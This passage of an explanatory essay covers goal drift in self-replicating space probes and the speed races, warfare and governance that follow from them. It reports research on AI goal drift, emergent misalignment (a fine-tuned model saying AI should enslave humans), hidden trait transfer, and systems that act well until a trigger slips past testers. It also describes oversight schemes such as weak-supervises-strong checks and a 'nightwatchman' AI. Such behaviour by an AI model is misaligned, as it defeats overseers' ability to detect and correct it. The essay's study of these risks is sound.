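Probes could drift from their original goals even if they copied their instructions perfectly, because each colony would have to interpret those instructions in new situations. Suppose the founders tell their probes to leave inhabited worlds alone. One colony finds a moon with complex chemistry that may or may not count as life, decides after studying it that it does not, and starts mining. Another colony meets an easier case first and settles on a broader definition. Each passes its conclusions to its daughter colonies, which extend them to new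 cases. After several hundred such decisions, one branch might protect any pond with complex chemistry while the other mined any planet without animals. A checksum would not detect this drift, because the wording of the instruction would be unchanged in both branches.

Wiley expected intelligence to prevent trouble, because a brilliant probe would notice if one of its daughter probes was abnormal. He argued that anyone who cannot imagine a group of wise humans turning into a cancer should not expect it of intelligent probes. Wise humans would be unlikely to start consuming planets, but over a few thousand years their descendants would very probably come to value different things, and each generation would regard its own values as normal. Intelligence makes crude malfunctions less likely, but it also gives a machine more ways to reinterpret its purpose.

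In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues give some reasons to expect machines' goals to be more stable than people's. Human goals change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. The researchers think evolution left people open to such changes because people pursue reproduction only indirectly, through rough guides such as hunger and affection, and the best guide depends on circumstances. If developers trained an AGI to pursue its intended goal directly, it is much less clear why training would favour a tendency to change it.

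Learning might accidentally change an AGI's goal, as happens with human values, unless engineers could keep the goal separate from the rest of the AGI's thinking. Most goals also depend on other concepts, as an order to protect inhabited worlds depends on the concept of life. Researchers call it an "ontological crisis" when a machine's understanding of the world changes so much that it is no longer clear what its goal refers to. Finnveden and colleagues think drift might be extremely rare, but they don't claim they can rule it out.

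### How machines might check one another's goals

They therefore describe ways in which an institution could stay the same even if some of its AI systems changed:

- It could regularly reset its systems to an earlier, well-tested state.
- When a hard case came up, it could start several fresh copies of the original system and give them the same evidence in different orders. If the verdict depended on the order, something other than the original goal would be deciding it.
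- Systems that had learned little could supervise those that had learned a lot, and block anything that looked catastrophic.
- Testers could put copies through simulated emergencies and examine their internal computations for signs of a new motive.
- If an argument kept causing disagreements, the institution could stop its systems from considering it.

Resetting would be especially useful for replicators. A colony could give every daughter the founders' original program and none of its own conclusions, apart from plain facts such as the positions of asteroids. The two definitions of life in the example would then last only as long as the colonies that adopted them, just as a probe with a bent arm need not have descendants with bent arms. However, each colony would have to work out the hard cases for itself. The safeguard could also fail because the parent controls the copying. A parent that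 had come to believe its new definition was right might change the blueprint, and a checksum would not help if the parent rewrote that too.

As with stored bits, voting among copies is reliable only if their errors are independent. If nine copies each misjudged one case in 100 at random, a majority would be wrong only about once in 80 million cases. But identical minds tend to make identical mistakes, so a bad argument that persuaded one copy would probably persuade all nine. Giving each copy the evidence in a different order helps only with mistakes that depend on the order.

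For complicated goals, Finnveden and colleagues would prefer that a central authority decide what the goal means and that every other system be checked for its willingness to follow those decisions. They recognise that the speed of light limits this. Probes thousands of light-years apart would each need to carry their own interpreter of the goal, and two of them could disagree for many generations before either detected it.

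Tests could also miss a system that behaved well until it met an input that it could recognise but testers could not produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Tools for reading a machine's internal computations might reveal this hidden behaviour if they worked well enough. Testers who study a dangerous argument may be persuaded by it, so some of them would have to watch for changes without seeing the argument.

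Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution using all these methods could practically eliminate drift from within. The surest method is to give up all progress, but probes could not fully adopt it.

### Evidence from present-day AI systems

Researchers have started to measure how well AI systems keep to a goal. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which several systems were given an explicit goal and then exposed to competing objectives during a long task. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some added software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. Even so, every system drifted to some extent, and they tended to drift more as the record of their earlier actions grew longer and they began to imitate it.

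Further training can change a system more than anyone intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On a set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. This kind of side effect would worry a probe's designers, because training for a narrow technical task changed seemingly unrelated behaviour.

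Cloud and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. They gave a model a fondness for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model then named owls as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. The effect appeared only when the two models had the same or nearly the same starting point, which would be true of every probe in a lineage. A colony that sent its descendants only factual data might therefore also pass on unintended traits.

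These experiments show that learning can change a system's goals and that inspecting the training data may not reveal the change. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both date from 2024, and their developers did not design them to resist drift above all else, so the results may be weak evidence about machines built for that purpose. The experiments also covered only single tasks and single rounds of training. If each generation of probes had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing its goals, a line of 10,000 generations would have a 37 per cent chance of keeping the original ones. To raise that to 99 per cent, the chance of a change in each generation would have to fall to about one in a million. To be 95 per cent confident that they had achieved this, engineers would need about three million trials without a failure, each as demanding as a full generation in space.

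## Whether faster lineages would have room to displace the others

Even if every probe keeps its makers' goals exactly, a lineage whose only goal is to spread could expand faster than one meant to use its stars for something else. In the earlier example of two founders, the faster copiers made up 98 per cent of all machines after ten cycles, but that example assumed unlimited material. In the real universe, the result depends on how much a humane goal slows a lineage down and how long the lineages can expand before unclaimed galaxies run out.

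### Shulman's Eudaimonians and Locusts

In a 2012 reply to Hanson on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, Carl Shulman imagines two neighbouring civilisations that begin expanding into an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, and they produce much less welfare or even cause misery. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would spread almost exactly as fast as the Locusts, because they could race at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant galaxies and only then turn to creating happy lives.

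The Eudaimonians' one unavoidable handicap is the weight of their instructions about what to do after settlement. Any probe needs AI to run it, maps of the sky and a vast store of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes). Shulman estimates that the extra instructions might add one part in a billion to this data. The engines, fuel, shielding and factory could weigh orders of magnitude more than the data store, so he thinks the instructions might slow a probe by only one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light-years behind the Locusts. Chance differences in the spacing of stars or in meteorite damage would matter far more.

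The probes' instructions could either set a fixed goal or require the probes to obey later orders from behind the frontier. Instructions to obey would weigh no more than a fixed goal, so the founders could keep some control while barely slowing the probes.

In an endless universe, even a speed advantage of a trillionth would eventually be decisive. Shulman considers two civilisations that start 10 light-years apart. After a trillion trillion light-years, the faster one would have surrounded the slower and taken nearly everything. But the accelerating expansion of space is carrying distant galaxies away from us, and most of them are already out of reach. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) puts the limit at 4.71 billion parsecs, or about 15 billion light-years, even for something that travels at the speed of light. (This and the other limits below use the galaxies' present distances.) A Locust fleet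 that started 10 light-years behind would need 10 trillion light-years to catch up, about 650 times as far as anything can go.

Shulman also asks when it would stop being worthwhile to burn resources for speed. Locusts behind the frontier might take solar systems apart to build rockets with a one in 10 trillion chance of catching up. They might dismantle clusters of galaxies to build telescopes and send advice that would make the frontier a trillionth faster. The Eudaimonians would do such things too, as long as the extra territory was worth more to them than the resources they burned. They would stop well before the end, because there would be less left to win as the universe filled up, and they would have no reason to burn the last stars they settled.

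### What patience requires

In the first comment under Shulman's post, Hanson agreed that a group controlling a large part of the initial frontier can end up with a large part of whatever resources remain unburned, provided it first competes as aggressively as everyone else and waits until its stars have fallen too far behind to help. He added that this takes "a lot of foresight and self-control."

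The condition about the initial frontier is compatible with Shulman's argument. If no group gains on another, each ends with about the share it started with, so a humane group that launches 1 per cent of the probes gets about 1 per cent of the galaxies. The condition about self-control is easier to meet with machines than with people. Another comment pointed out that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. Founders would still have to write a good rule for when to stop racing, because a colony that stopped too early would lose stars to the Locusts and one that stopped too late would have little left to use.

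Another reader raised further objections. A mutation might produce probes that dropped the humane goal and spread faster, which Shulman answered by pointing to the error correction described in the last section. Settlers might have to spend everything they had on defence. And it might be hard to find anyone to build humane probes, since their makers would gain nothing personally and simple reproducers would be easier to make. The reply was that a launch requires mobilising huge resources, and few people would support a project to create Locusts. A humane project could offer its backers scientific information, protection against aliens and perhaps, over many millions of years, material sent home on slow orbits. This makes a large coalition less likely to launch Locusts deliberately, but a small group could still do so if the cost fell far enough.

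The same reader worried that the probes themselves might suffer. If every probe that ran out of energy felt something like starvation, the race might cause more misery than the later settlements could make up for. Other commenters replied that probes would consist mostly of engines, fuel and shielding, with little computing power, whereas a settled star could support vastly more minds under better conditions. The reader came to think the original objection had been too pessimistic. On the commenters' argument, the probes might still suffer, but their experiences would probably be a small part of the total.

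### The price of the last fraction of light speed

The trillionth accounts only for the weight of the instructions. If the Locusts also use more fuel, Eudaimonians who save theirs for later will fall much further behind. The kinetic energy of a probe of mass m is (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). The table shows the energy needed for extra speed and the lead it gives over a billion light-years, ignoring the expansion of space.

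| Speed | Kinetic energy, in multiples of mc² | Arrival after a light signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 1.3 | 111 million years |
| 0.99c | 6.1 | 10.1 million years |
| 0.999c | 21.4 | 1 million years |
| 0.9999c | 69.7 | 100,000 years |
| 0.99999c | 223 | 10,000 years |

Over a billion light-years, increasing a probe's speed from 0.99c to 0.999c takes about 3.5 times the energy and saves about 9 million years. Going from 0.999c to 0.9999c more than triples the energy again and saves only another 900,000 years.

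A probe must also carry fuel to stop when it arrives, which raises the energy needed to launch it. By Sandberg's formula, even a probe with a perfect rocket, which turns all its fuel into light, must weigh 14 times as much as its payload to stop from 0.99c and 45 times as much to stop from 0.999c. With the braking fuel included, launching at 0.999c takes about 11 times as much energy per kilogram of payload as launching at 0.99c.

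Locusts who reached a galaxy like the Milky Way 9 million years before the Eudaimonians could claim every star in it first. Michael Hart estimated in 1975 that probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light could spread through the galaxy in 650,000 to 2 million years, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026). The physicist Jay Olson, in *Cosmic expansion is a given. Who inherits the cosmos is not*, expects fast replicators to fill the Milky Way in less than a million years.

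Faster probes can also reach more galaxies. Because space expands during the flight, a probe launched at 0.99c gets no farther than 4.09 billion parsecs, and about a third of the volume that light could reach lies beyond that distance. Faster locusts would have part of this outer region to themselves.

Each side therefore has a reason to match the other's speed until going faster would gain too little time to matter. If claiming a galaxy takes about a million years, most of the advantage is gone by 0.9999c, although even a 90,000-year lead would secure some of the stars. Heat may end the competition at a lower speed. The thin gas between the stars hits a fast probe like a beam of protons. Sandberg calculates that this would heat a one-metre cube to the melting point of iron at about 0.997c, while a long rod with a front of one square centimetre could reach about 0.99995c.

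### How much the race would burn

If a power turns a fraction f of its launch material into probes and the rest into energy to drive them, the probes can reach a speed of

v = c√(1 − f²)

At 0.999c, f is about 4.5 per cent, so more than 95 per cent of the launch material becomes energy. That material can still be a tiny part of what the settlers gain, so using it need not be the waste suggested by the title of Hanson's 1998 paper. With perfect conversion of matter into energy, one solar system could send 540 billion tonnes of probes to each of the 10¹⁵ stars in a supercluster at 0.96c. Sandberg concludes that pursuing speed would not waste significant resources compared with the space it opened up.

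Burning resources to launch faster probes is also useful for only a short time. Suppose a frontier moves at 0.99c and settlers near Earth send faster probes after it. Over 13 billion light-years, the frontier falls about 130 million years behind a light signal, so a probe that leaves more than 130 million years after the frontier can never catch it. The Sun will shine for about another five billion years, so settlers who could draw only on sunlight would use less than 3 per cent of its remaining output before further launches became pointless. With a frontier at 0.999c, they would use less than 0.3 per cent.

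A recent discussion begun by Wei Dai challenges both calculations. Dai accepts that extra speed eventually brings almost no advantage, but argues that settlers could still gain by sending more ships, including warships. If it were impractical to cross the universe in one flight, colonies in the middle would keep finding new targets within range. If they could use small black holes to turn a star's mass into energy quickly, they would not have to wait for sunlight.

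Sandberg had noticed part of this problem. Once both sides travel at the highest possible speed, the side that sends more probes to a galaxy is more likely to win it, just as someone with more lottery tickets is more likely to win the lottery. There is no obvious limit to how many probes each side would send. In the example given earlier, where two powers divide a new galaxy in proportion to the resources each uses, they use up half of everything they own. That result depends on the rule for dividing the galaxy. If ten probes per galaxy almost guarantee a safe arrival and all arrive at about the same moment, it is unclear why a thousand would win a hundred times as much.

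Another participant once thought Hanson was probably right that an uncoordinated race would squander most of the galaxy's resources, but after studying the question put the probability at about 30 per cent. They cited the falling returns to speed, the need for more shielding, the difficulty of using up a star quickly and the chance of reaching every star in one or two hops. They also thought there were no strong arguments either way, which is a fair description of the evidence. Hanson's 1998 model lets settlers choose both the speed and the number of their probes, but it doesn't estimate how much of the galaxy's resources the race would consume.

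### Copying a ruthless rival's strategy

Dai was mainly criticising an assumption about AI that resembles Shulman's argument, in which the Eudaimonians copy what the Locusts do. *The strategy-stealing assumption* describes a world where unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of resources and humans control 99 per cent. If the humans formed 99 groups and each gained influence as effectively as the AI, they should by symmetry end up with 99 per cent of the influence.

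Copying a rival's strategy preserves each side's share of what remains, but not the total. It also fails when one side can make a threat that the other cannot. Dai illustrates this with a game between A and B, which could be two groups of settlers. A values its own victory at 3, B's at 2 and mutual ruin at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and anything else at 0. A moves first and may surrender, pass or gamble. A side that gambles has a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of ruining both. If A passes, B has the same choices. If both pass, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning.

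B would gamble if it had the chance, since 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A can therefore expect only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 if it passes. It can expect 1.8 if it gambles, but it gets 2 if it surrenders at once, so it surrenders. Although the two sides are equally strong, A loses because it cares whether the prize survives.

This is a weakness in any plan that relies on matching a rival's behaviour, but the result holds only if A finds B's victory fairly acceptable. If A valued B's victory at less than 1.8, it would gamble instead. Eudaimonians who thought a Locust universe worthless would therefore fight, at the risk of ruining everything, and would give way only to rivals whose values they found acceptable. One participant expected the two sides to negotiate and thought strongly Locust-like values unlikely. Negotiation could prevent ruin, but the side that minded it less would probably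 still get the better deal.

### Every galaxy from one solar system

In Hanson's models, settlers advance in hops. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how a civilisation could instead launch probes from one solar system directly to every galaxy it could ever reach. Apart from the longer flight and greater risk of collisions, reaching a distant galaxy is hardly more difficult than reaching a near one, because the probe coasts for nearly the whole journey.

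Armstrong and Sandberg's plan begins with automated factories that take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors. Each new collector powers further mining, so the work speeds up, and in their model it takes 31 years. Fixed launchers then fire the probes, which carry fuel only for braking. The part that copies itself weighs 30 grams, a guess based on nature, where a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak that makes more acorns. But an acorn doesn't have to start on a bare asteroid, so they repeat the calculation with a 500-tonne replicator, roughly the mass in Freitas's 1980 design.

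| Braking rocket | Launch speed | Farthest reach (light-years) | Galaxies in reach | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5c | 4 billion | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 0.8c | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 13.3 billion | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

Each launch time is how long the Sun would take to supply the energy if the collectors captured a third of its output and the launchers wasted half of that. Two probes go to each galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at 0.99c, where a speck of dust weighing about a billionth of a gram could destroy one. Even the longest launch takes less than 12,000 years, while the journeys last billions of years.

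Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the design. The number of probes needed for one to survive grows exponentially with the density of dust. By their formula, a civilisation would have to send about 31 probes at 0.99c to each of the farthest galaxies, but with ten times as much dust it would have to send about 31¹⁰, or roughly 800 trillion. In that case, they say, it would be difficult to get beyond the Milky Way's small group of galaxies. The civilisation would then have to use slower probes, better shields or shorter hops.

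### Three generations instead of thousands

On arriving in a galaxy, each replicator would build its own solar collectors and launch copies of itself at nearly every star there. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that two or three generations would be enough to claim almost every star within reach. By contrast, a lineage that crosses the Milky Way in hops of 10 light-years goes through 10,000 generations.

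The number of generations matters because a small advantage compounds each time the machines copy themselves. Suppose one machine in a billion belongs to a type that leaves 1 per cent more successors than the rest. After n generations, its numbers have grown by a factor of 1.01ⁿ relative to the others. After three generations, its share is only about 3 per cent larger, still about one machine in a billion. After 2,100 generations, it makes up more than half of all the machines.

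With fewer generations, a lineage can also tolerate a much higher chance of change in each one. As calculated in the last section, for 99 per cent confidence that a line of 10,000 generations will keep its goals, the chance of change per generation can be no more than about one in a million. Over three generations, it could be as high as one in 300. A mutant would also have little room to spread. If a probe changed on its way to a distant galaxy, its descendants might take that galaxy, but other probes would already be on their way to the neighbouring ones.

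Precautions would also delay a lineage less. In the earlier example, a check that added three years to every generation put a lineage more than 1,100 light-years behind after 100,000 years. With only three generations, the same check adds nine years in total, however far the probes go. Buhler's claim that concern for suffering would keep slowing a lineage is therefore much weaker when the machines rarely stop.

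In his 2008 essay, Hanson says that even one or two founders determined to win whatever the sacrifice might be enough for his method to work, if the competition lasts enough generations. Armstrong and Sandberg reject his assumption that no probe can reliably cross a million light-years in one voyage. Without that assumption, a few determined founders would have to win at the launch. Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation supports them, but nobody has sent a machine even one light-year or kept one working for a million years, so neither assumption is based on experience.

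### Which launches favour which result

Direct launches leave little room for selection along the way, but a group with more resources still has an advantage at the start. Sandberg finds that when two groups launch from the same place with the same technology and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources takes everything. It can send a probe of the same mass to each of its rival's targets and use the remainder to make its own probes faster. A humane group with 40 per cent of the resources might then get nothing, whereas Hanson allowed it a large share. If both sides have enough resources to reach the highest possible speed, this advantage disappears, and the result depends on luck and the number of probes.

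A poorer group can sometimes arrive first by stopping at nearby stars for resources. In one of Sandberg's examples, the richer group has 80 per cent of a solar system's resources and flies 200 light-years at 0.83c, arriving after 240 years. The poorer group can reach only 0.55c and would take 361 years. If it first spreads to nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive in 214 years, but it has to gather resources for more than seven years and less than forty. The richer group could have prevented this by claiming the nearby stars first, so both groups have a reason to expand locally before the long flight.

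A late launch is a greater disadvantage near home than far away. Suppose a humane group waits 1,000 years while its rival launches at 0.99c. Over a billion light-years, the humane group could catch up by flying one part in a million faster, which takes about 0.006 per cent more kinetic energy. Over 50,000 light-years it could not catch up at any speed, because the rival would arrive only about 500 years later than light would. The late group would lose most of the Milky Way but could still compete for distant galaxies, where nearly all the resources are. Its rival might use the Milky Way's energy to launch a second, faster wave, so the late group would have to leave before that wave was ready.

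Slower probes have more reason to stop. They lose speed relative to the galaxies around them as space expands, and stopping lets them accelerate again. Sandberg reports that a stop every billion years extends a probe's reach by 86 per cent at 0.5c, while stopping brings much less benefit very close to the speed of light. Even so, a lineage that stops every billion years goes through perhaps dozens of generations, far fewer than one that settles a single galaxy star by star.

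Hanson's result is most likely if probes often fail on long flights and have to stop many times to copy themselves, as in his 1998 model. Over thousands of generations, lineages would then benefit from any small gain in speed, and settlers who paused or kept something in reserve would keep falling behind. His result could also hold inside each galaxy if probes crossed directly between galaxies but then spread from star to star. That competition would end once the galaxy's stars had been claimed, probably within a few million years.

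Shulman's result is most likely if probes make a few very long flights, travel close to a shared speed limit, and carry goals that do not change on the way. Humane settlers would then keep roughly the share they had at launch. If long flights prove as reliable as Armstrong and Sandberg expect, this is the more plausible outcome, and a group's resources at launch would matter far more than how strongly its machines prioritised spreading.

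Neither result rules out waste after the race is over. Sandberg warns that most of the value of the universe's resources may lie in the very distant future, and that using them too early could reduce that value by a factor of 10³⁰. Settlers could avoid that loss by waiting, but only if nobody took their stars in the meantime.

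## Whether settlers could hold what they claim

Settlers who save their stars for the distant future need to be sure that nobody can take those stars. If conquest takes few resources, selection continues long after the frontier has passed, and it favours lineages that fight well. The first division of territory may last as long as the settlers do if conquest requires a lot of resources.

Beren Millidge's *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025) argues that conquest would take a very large amount of resources. Millidge, an AI researcher who cautions that he is not a physicist, imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. Each galaxy has its own single ruling civilisation, and both civilisations have reached the limits of technology under known physics. In a 2026 talk, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours retold the argument and discussed its implications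 for the long-run future.

### Three ways to attack another galaxy

A laser gives no warning, because nothing can arrive ahead of its light. Wiblin supposes that a whole galaxy's solar collectors could focus 10³⁵ watts on one target, enough to pull the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second (his figure of a few microseconds is too short). But the attackers would see the target as it was 2.5 million years earlier, and their beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could still hit stars and planets, which follow predictable paths. A habitat that had unpredictably changed its speed by one kilometre per second could, ignoring gravity, be anywhere within 17 light-years of where they expected it.

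Focusing the beam would also take a much larger array than the lasers Millidge has in mind, which are thousands of kilometres across. To concentrate infrared light on a spot 600 kilometres wide in Andromeda, an array would have to be nearly 100 million kilometres across, about two-thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A swarm of collectors around a star could be that wide, so the weapon remains possible. An unsigned review, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, objects that lasers spread across a galaxy could not be synchronised into one beam during a battle. Their operators could still agree in advance on a time to fire separate beams at the same place.

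The second weapon is a solid projectile travelling at close to the speed of light. At 0.9c, one kilogram carries as much energy as 28 million tonnes of TNT, so it needs no explosive, and it can correct its aim as it approaches. But the light from its launch arrives first, so defenders at a distance d have at most d/v − d/c to prepare for a projectile travelling at speed v.

| Distance | Age of the attackers' picture when a beam hits | Longest warning at 0.9c | Longest warning at 0.99c |
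|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 20 years | 13 months | 5 weeks |
| 1,000 light-years | 2,000 years | 111 years | 10 years |
| 50,000 light-years | 100,000 years | 5,600 years | 505 years |
| 2.5 million light-years | 5 million years | 278,000 years | 25,000 years |

Defenders only need to make a projectile miss, not destroy it. Launching a one-tonne projectile at 0.9c takes at least 1.2 × 10²⁰ joules. If a defensive laser reaches it a year before it arrives, a sideways push of a third of a metre per second makes it miss by 10,000 kilometres. The laser can provide that push by delivering a few million joules to the projectile's surface, which boils material off. Even if only a billionth of the laser's light hit the projectile, the defenders would use less than a ten-thousandth of the attackers' energy. The projectile can steer back, so the defenders would also have to blind its sensors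 or exhaust its fuel.

This defence depends on seeing the projectile early. If sensors at the target first detect it one light-hour away, it arrives less than seven minutes later. A laser fired immediately would have to give it a sideways speed of nearly 50 kilometres per second to make it miss by the same distance.

An invasion fleet looks least promising because it has to stop. Even with a perfect rocket, a ship that brakes from 0.9c must set out weighing more than four times its payload. Its exhaust would point at the defenders for thousands of years. The unsigned review notes that a magnetic sail could brake against the thin gas between galaxies without fuel. In a passage reproduced by Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), Millidge answers that the drag would make the sail glow in every direction and reveal the fleet.

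Any invaders who landed would face defenders who had claimed the accessible resources millions of years earlier. Reinforcements would take decades or centuries to reach the defenders and millions of years to reach the invaders. The invaders' best hope would be to slip a few replicators into regions wrecked by earlier bombardment and let them multiply until they could fight at close range. Wiblin thinks a galaxy-wide sensor network could find and destroy them, but admits the network would have to work almost perfectly while under attack.

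### What a safe civilisation gives up

Millidge's conclusion applies to defenders who prepare. They would take the hydrogen out of their stars, share it among billions of habitats on irregular orbits, and hide reserves of industry and weapons for a counter-attack. Attacking such a civilisation would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog." He also suggests sheltering behind a black hole, but the unsigned review rightly objects that the black hole's gravity would bend light around it and focus some on the shelter.

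Dispersal wastes some energy and slows communication. Very large minds that need their hardware packed closely together could not disperse, so they would be dangerous to build. Some lineages would accept dispersal more easily than others. Machines that only want to last can live anywhere, but settlers who want to fill planets with people would have to leave those people on the easiest targets in the galaxy or move them into habitats. Selection could therefore continue to favour some ways of life even if defence usually won.

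Millidge thinks the defenders' advantage is much smaller between neighbouring stars, or between factions that share a galaxy. At 10 light-years, the habitat in the earlier example could move only about four times the Earth–Sun distance before the beam arrived. The attackers would have to search an area some 60 billion times smaller than in Andromeda. Torres fears wars between settlers around nearby stars, and at those distances defence is relatively weak.

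### Attacks that might still work

Millidge accepts that a young settlement is vulnerable. If industry doubles every 10 years, a colony that landed 200 years ago has about a million times as much industry as one that has just arrived. The older colony could easily destroy the newer one until growth slowed and the gap closed. Millidge therefore expects short wars in galaxies that rival lineages reach at about the same time, where military strength would still matter. Humanity is more exposed than any such colony, since nearly everyone lives on one planet with a predictable orbit. Wiblin thinks an attack in the next thousand years is unlikely, because there hasn't been one in the past billion years.

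Attackers who want to destroy a civilisation rather than take its territory may not care that war is unprofitable. Millidge and Wiblin both treat ideological hatred as an exception to their conclusion, though Wiblin argues that such an attacker might get what it wanted more easily by negotiating, and that other civilisations might see the war and intervene. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), a paper on deterrence between civilisations, argues that no attack is certain to succeed completely and that a weapon capable of a perfect first strike is much harder to build than one for retaliation. But retaliation deters only attackers whom the victims can identify and who mind losing what they have. Neither Millidge nor Wiblin deals with the self-spreading catastrophes that concern Stone, such as vacuum decay, which a civilisation could not survive by dispersing within a galaxy.

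Subversion is a more serious gap in the argument. Millidge sets it aside in a footnote, saying that cyber warfare will probably favour defenders in the long run because cryptography does. He also assumes a united civilisation with error correction everywhere, which would leave few openings for hostile ideas. Cryptography can show who sent a message, but it can't stop a bad argument from persuading a machine or repair a flaw in the software that reads incoming signals. A message has no mass to accelerate or stop, so most of the physics that protects a galaxy from projectiles and fleets doesn't protect it from subversion.

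A lineage of identical machines would be especially vulnerable, because an enemy might take control of all of them with one well-chosen message. Probes that people can still steer are also probably easier for an enemy to subvert than probes that obey nobody.

### How much is left for other purposes

The unsigned review also objects that Millidge assumes two equal sides, although real rivals would usually be unequal. A large enough attacker could overwhelm any defence, but it might still lose more than it gained. Suppose that overcoming one unit of defensive spending takes k units of attack, and that a settled region devotes a share d of its resources to defence. An attacker who wants only the resources must spend kd to win at most 1 − d. The attack stops being worthwhile when

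d ≥ 1/(1 + k)

| Cost of attack relative to defence (k) | Share the defenders must spend |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

If k is 100, a lineage could spend 1 per cent of its resources on defence and the rest on music, and a neighbour that cared only about growth would have no reason to attack it. Wiblin similarly argues that a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would end up with more of them by staying in its own galaxy. Assadi lists this kind of strong defensive advantage among the ways to avoid an evolutionary future. Lineages with very different goals could all survive, so selection would have much less influence on what settled regions were like.

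If k is 1, defenders must devote half of everything they own to defence, and those who devote less tend to disappear. Neither Millidge nor Wiblin estimates k, but their reasoning suggests that it is high between distant galaxies and lower between neighbouring stars. The calculation assumes that attackers judge their chances correctly and don't hope to win by subversion.

The expansion of space will eventually put other clusters of galaxies out of reach, as Sandberg told 80,000 Hours. But gravity will keep the Milky Way and Andromeda together, so settlers there could still reach one another.

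### One lineage or many

Strong defence also protects settlements that go badly. Wiblin expects the scramble for unclaimed territory to last a few million years. After that, he thinks, as MacAskill does, that whoever reached a galaxy first will probably keep it. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that others might be unable to stop a civilisation that created suffering on an astronomical scale.

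The makers of a lineage would have the same difficulty with their own machines. If one colony's goals drift and it fortifies itself before anyone notices, the other colonies may be unable to take it back. Their own defences would limit how far the altered machines could spread, but the altered colony's defences would make its first territory permanent.

If one faithful lineage settles a whole region, its colonies have little reason to fight one another and need to defend only the outer border. In a spherical region with a radius of 1,000 light-years, about 3 per cent of the stars lie within 10 light-years of that border. If 1,000 lineages divide the same region into equal, roughly spherical parts, about 27 per cent of the stars lie that close to a border. The divided region would probably have to devote more resources to defence, and more of its people would live near borders, where defence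 is weakest.

It would also have trouble enforcing agreements. Forethought imagines someone on Earth and someone in Andromeda who each promise to run the kinds of minds that the other values. The person in Andromeda could cheat for two million years before the other found out. Even then, the person on Earth could do little except stop cooperating.

A single lineage repeats any mistake in its goals at every star. A patchwork of lineages confines most mistakes to the region where they began, though not catastrophes that spread by themselves. It can also give more people a say in the future, provided that many different groups take part in the launches. If one small group founded every region, people would have little more choice than if there were only one region.

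### Conflict over central control

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects humanity's descendants to meet aliens in about a billion years. He predicts that the two will struggle for control of the distant future, clashing at their borders and competing to shape the culture of the next hundred billion years. He finds it hard to guess what they would disagree about.

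Hanson finds the conflict within a civilisation easier to predict, and he thinks it would come much sooner. He expects a strong world government within a few centuries, because human organisations have kept growing in size and scope and most people want governments to do more about large problems. That government might manage economic competition, population growth and changes in values. Artificial life would make all three more urgent by speeding up natural selection. Independent colonies could undo any of these policies and would lower the status of the people in charge.

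Those authorities would want to control the colonies or forbid them. Control is difficult because colonists can't wait decades for permission, and can't take part in government as equals without slowing it down enormously. A garrison might not help. One reader of Overcoming Bias asked why soldiers stationed permanently 25 light-years away, whose replacements would take generations to arrive, would keep obeying orders from home. A ban can fail if even one group escapes and keeps expanding. Hanson thinks the authorities may therefore prohibit interstellar settlement beyond some manageable limit, while rebels look for a way out.

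Strong defence would make this conflict more intense. A government that could reconquer a rebel colony could let people leave and deal with trouble later, but one that could not would have to stop them before they left, or at least before they had fortified their first star. Hanson warns that a civilisation which forbids expansion will be at a great disadvantage when it meets one that does not. Defence reduces that disadvantage but does not remove it. Another reader pointed to Afghanistan, which he thought empires had found not worth the effort of holding, and suggested that a small civilisation might survive in the same way inside a much larger one, keeping its own stars but losing everything around them.

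Forethought proposes to let people leave under supervision. Every probe would carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that stayed more powerful than anyone else in the colony. It would stop the inhabitants from seizing other people's stars, using up resources in a race, building weapons that could destroy the universe or creating suffering on a vast scale. Otherwise they would govern themselves. No probe could leave the colony without a copy of the nightwatchman, and legitimate authorities could send it new rules.

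The proposal resembles Bostrom's suggestion that colonisers should carry a built-in desire to obey a singleton's laws, and Forethought acknowledges that it would be a form of lock-in. If all the nightwatchmen were identical, one fault could affect every colony. Using different designs would contain some faults but make it more likely that at least one design was faulty. If each of 100 designs had an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one was flawed. That risk would be reasonable to accept if a flaw could ruin only one region, but far too high if it could let somebody trigger vacuum decay.

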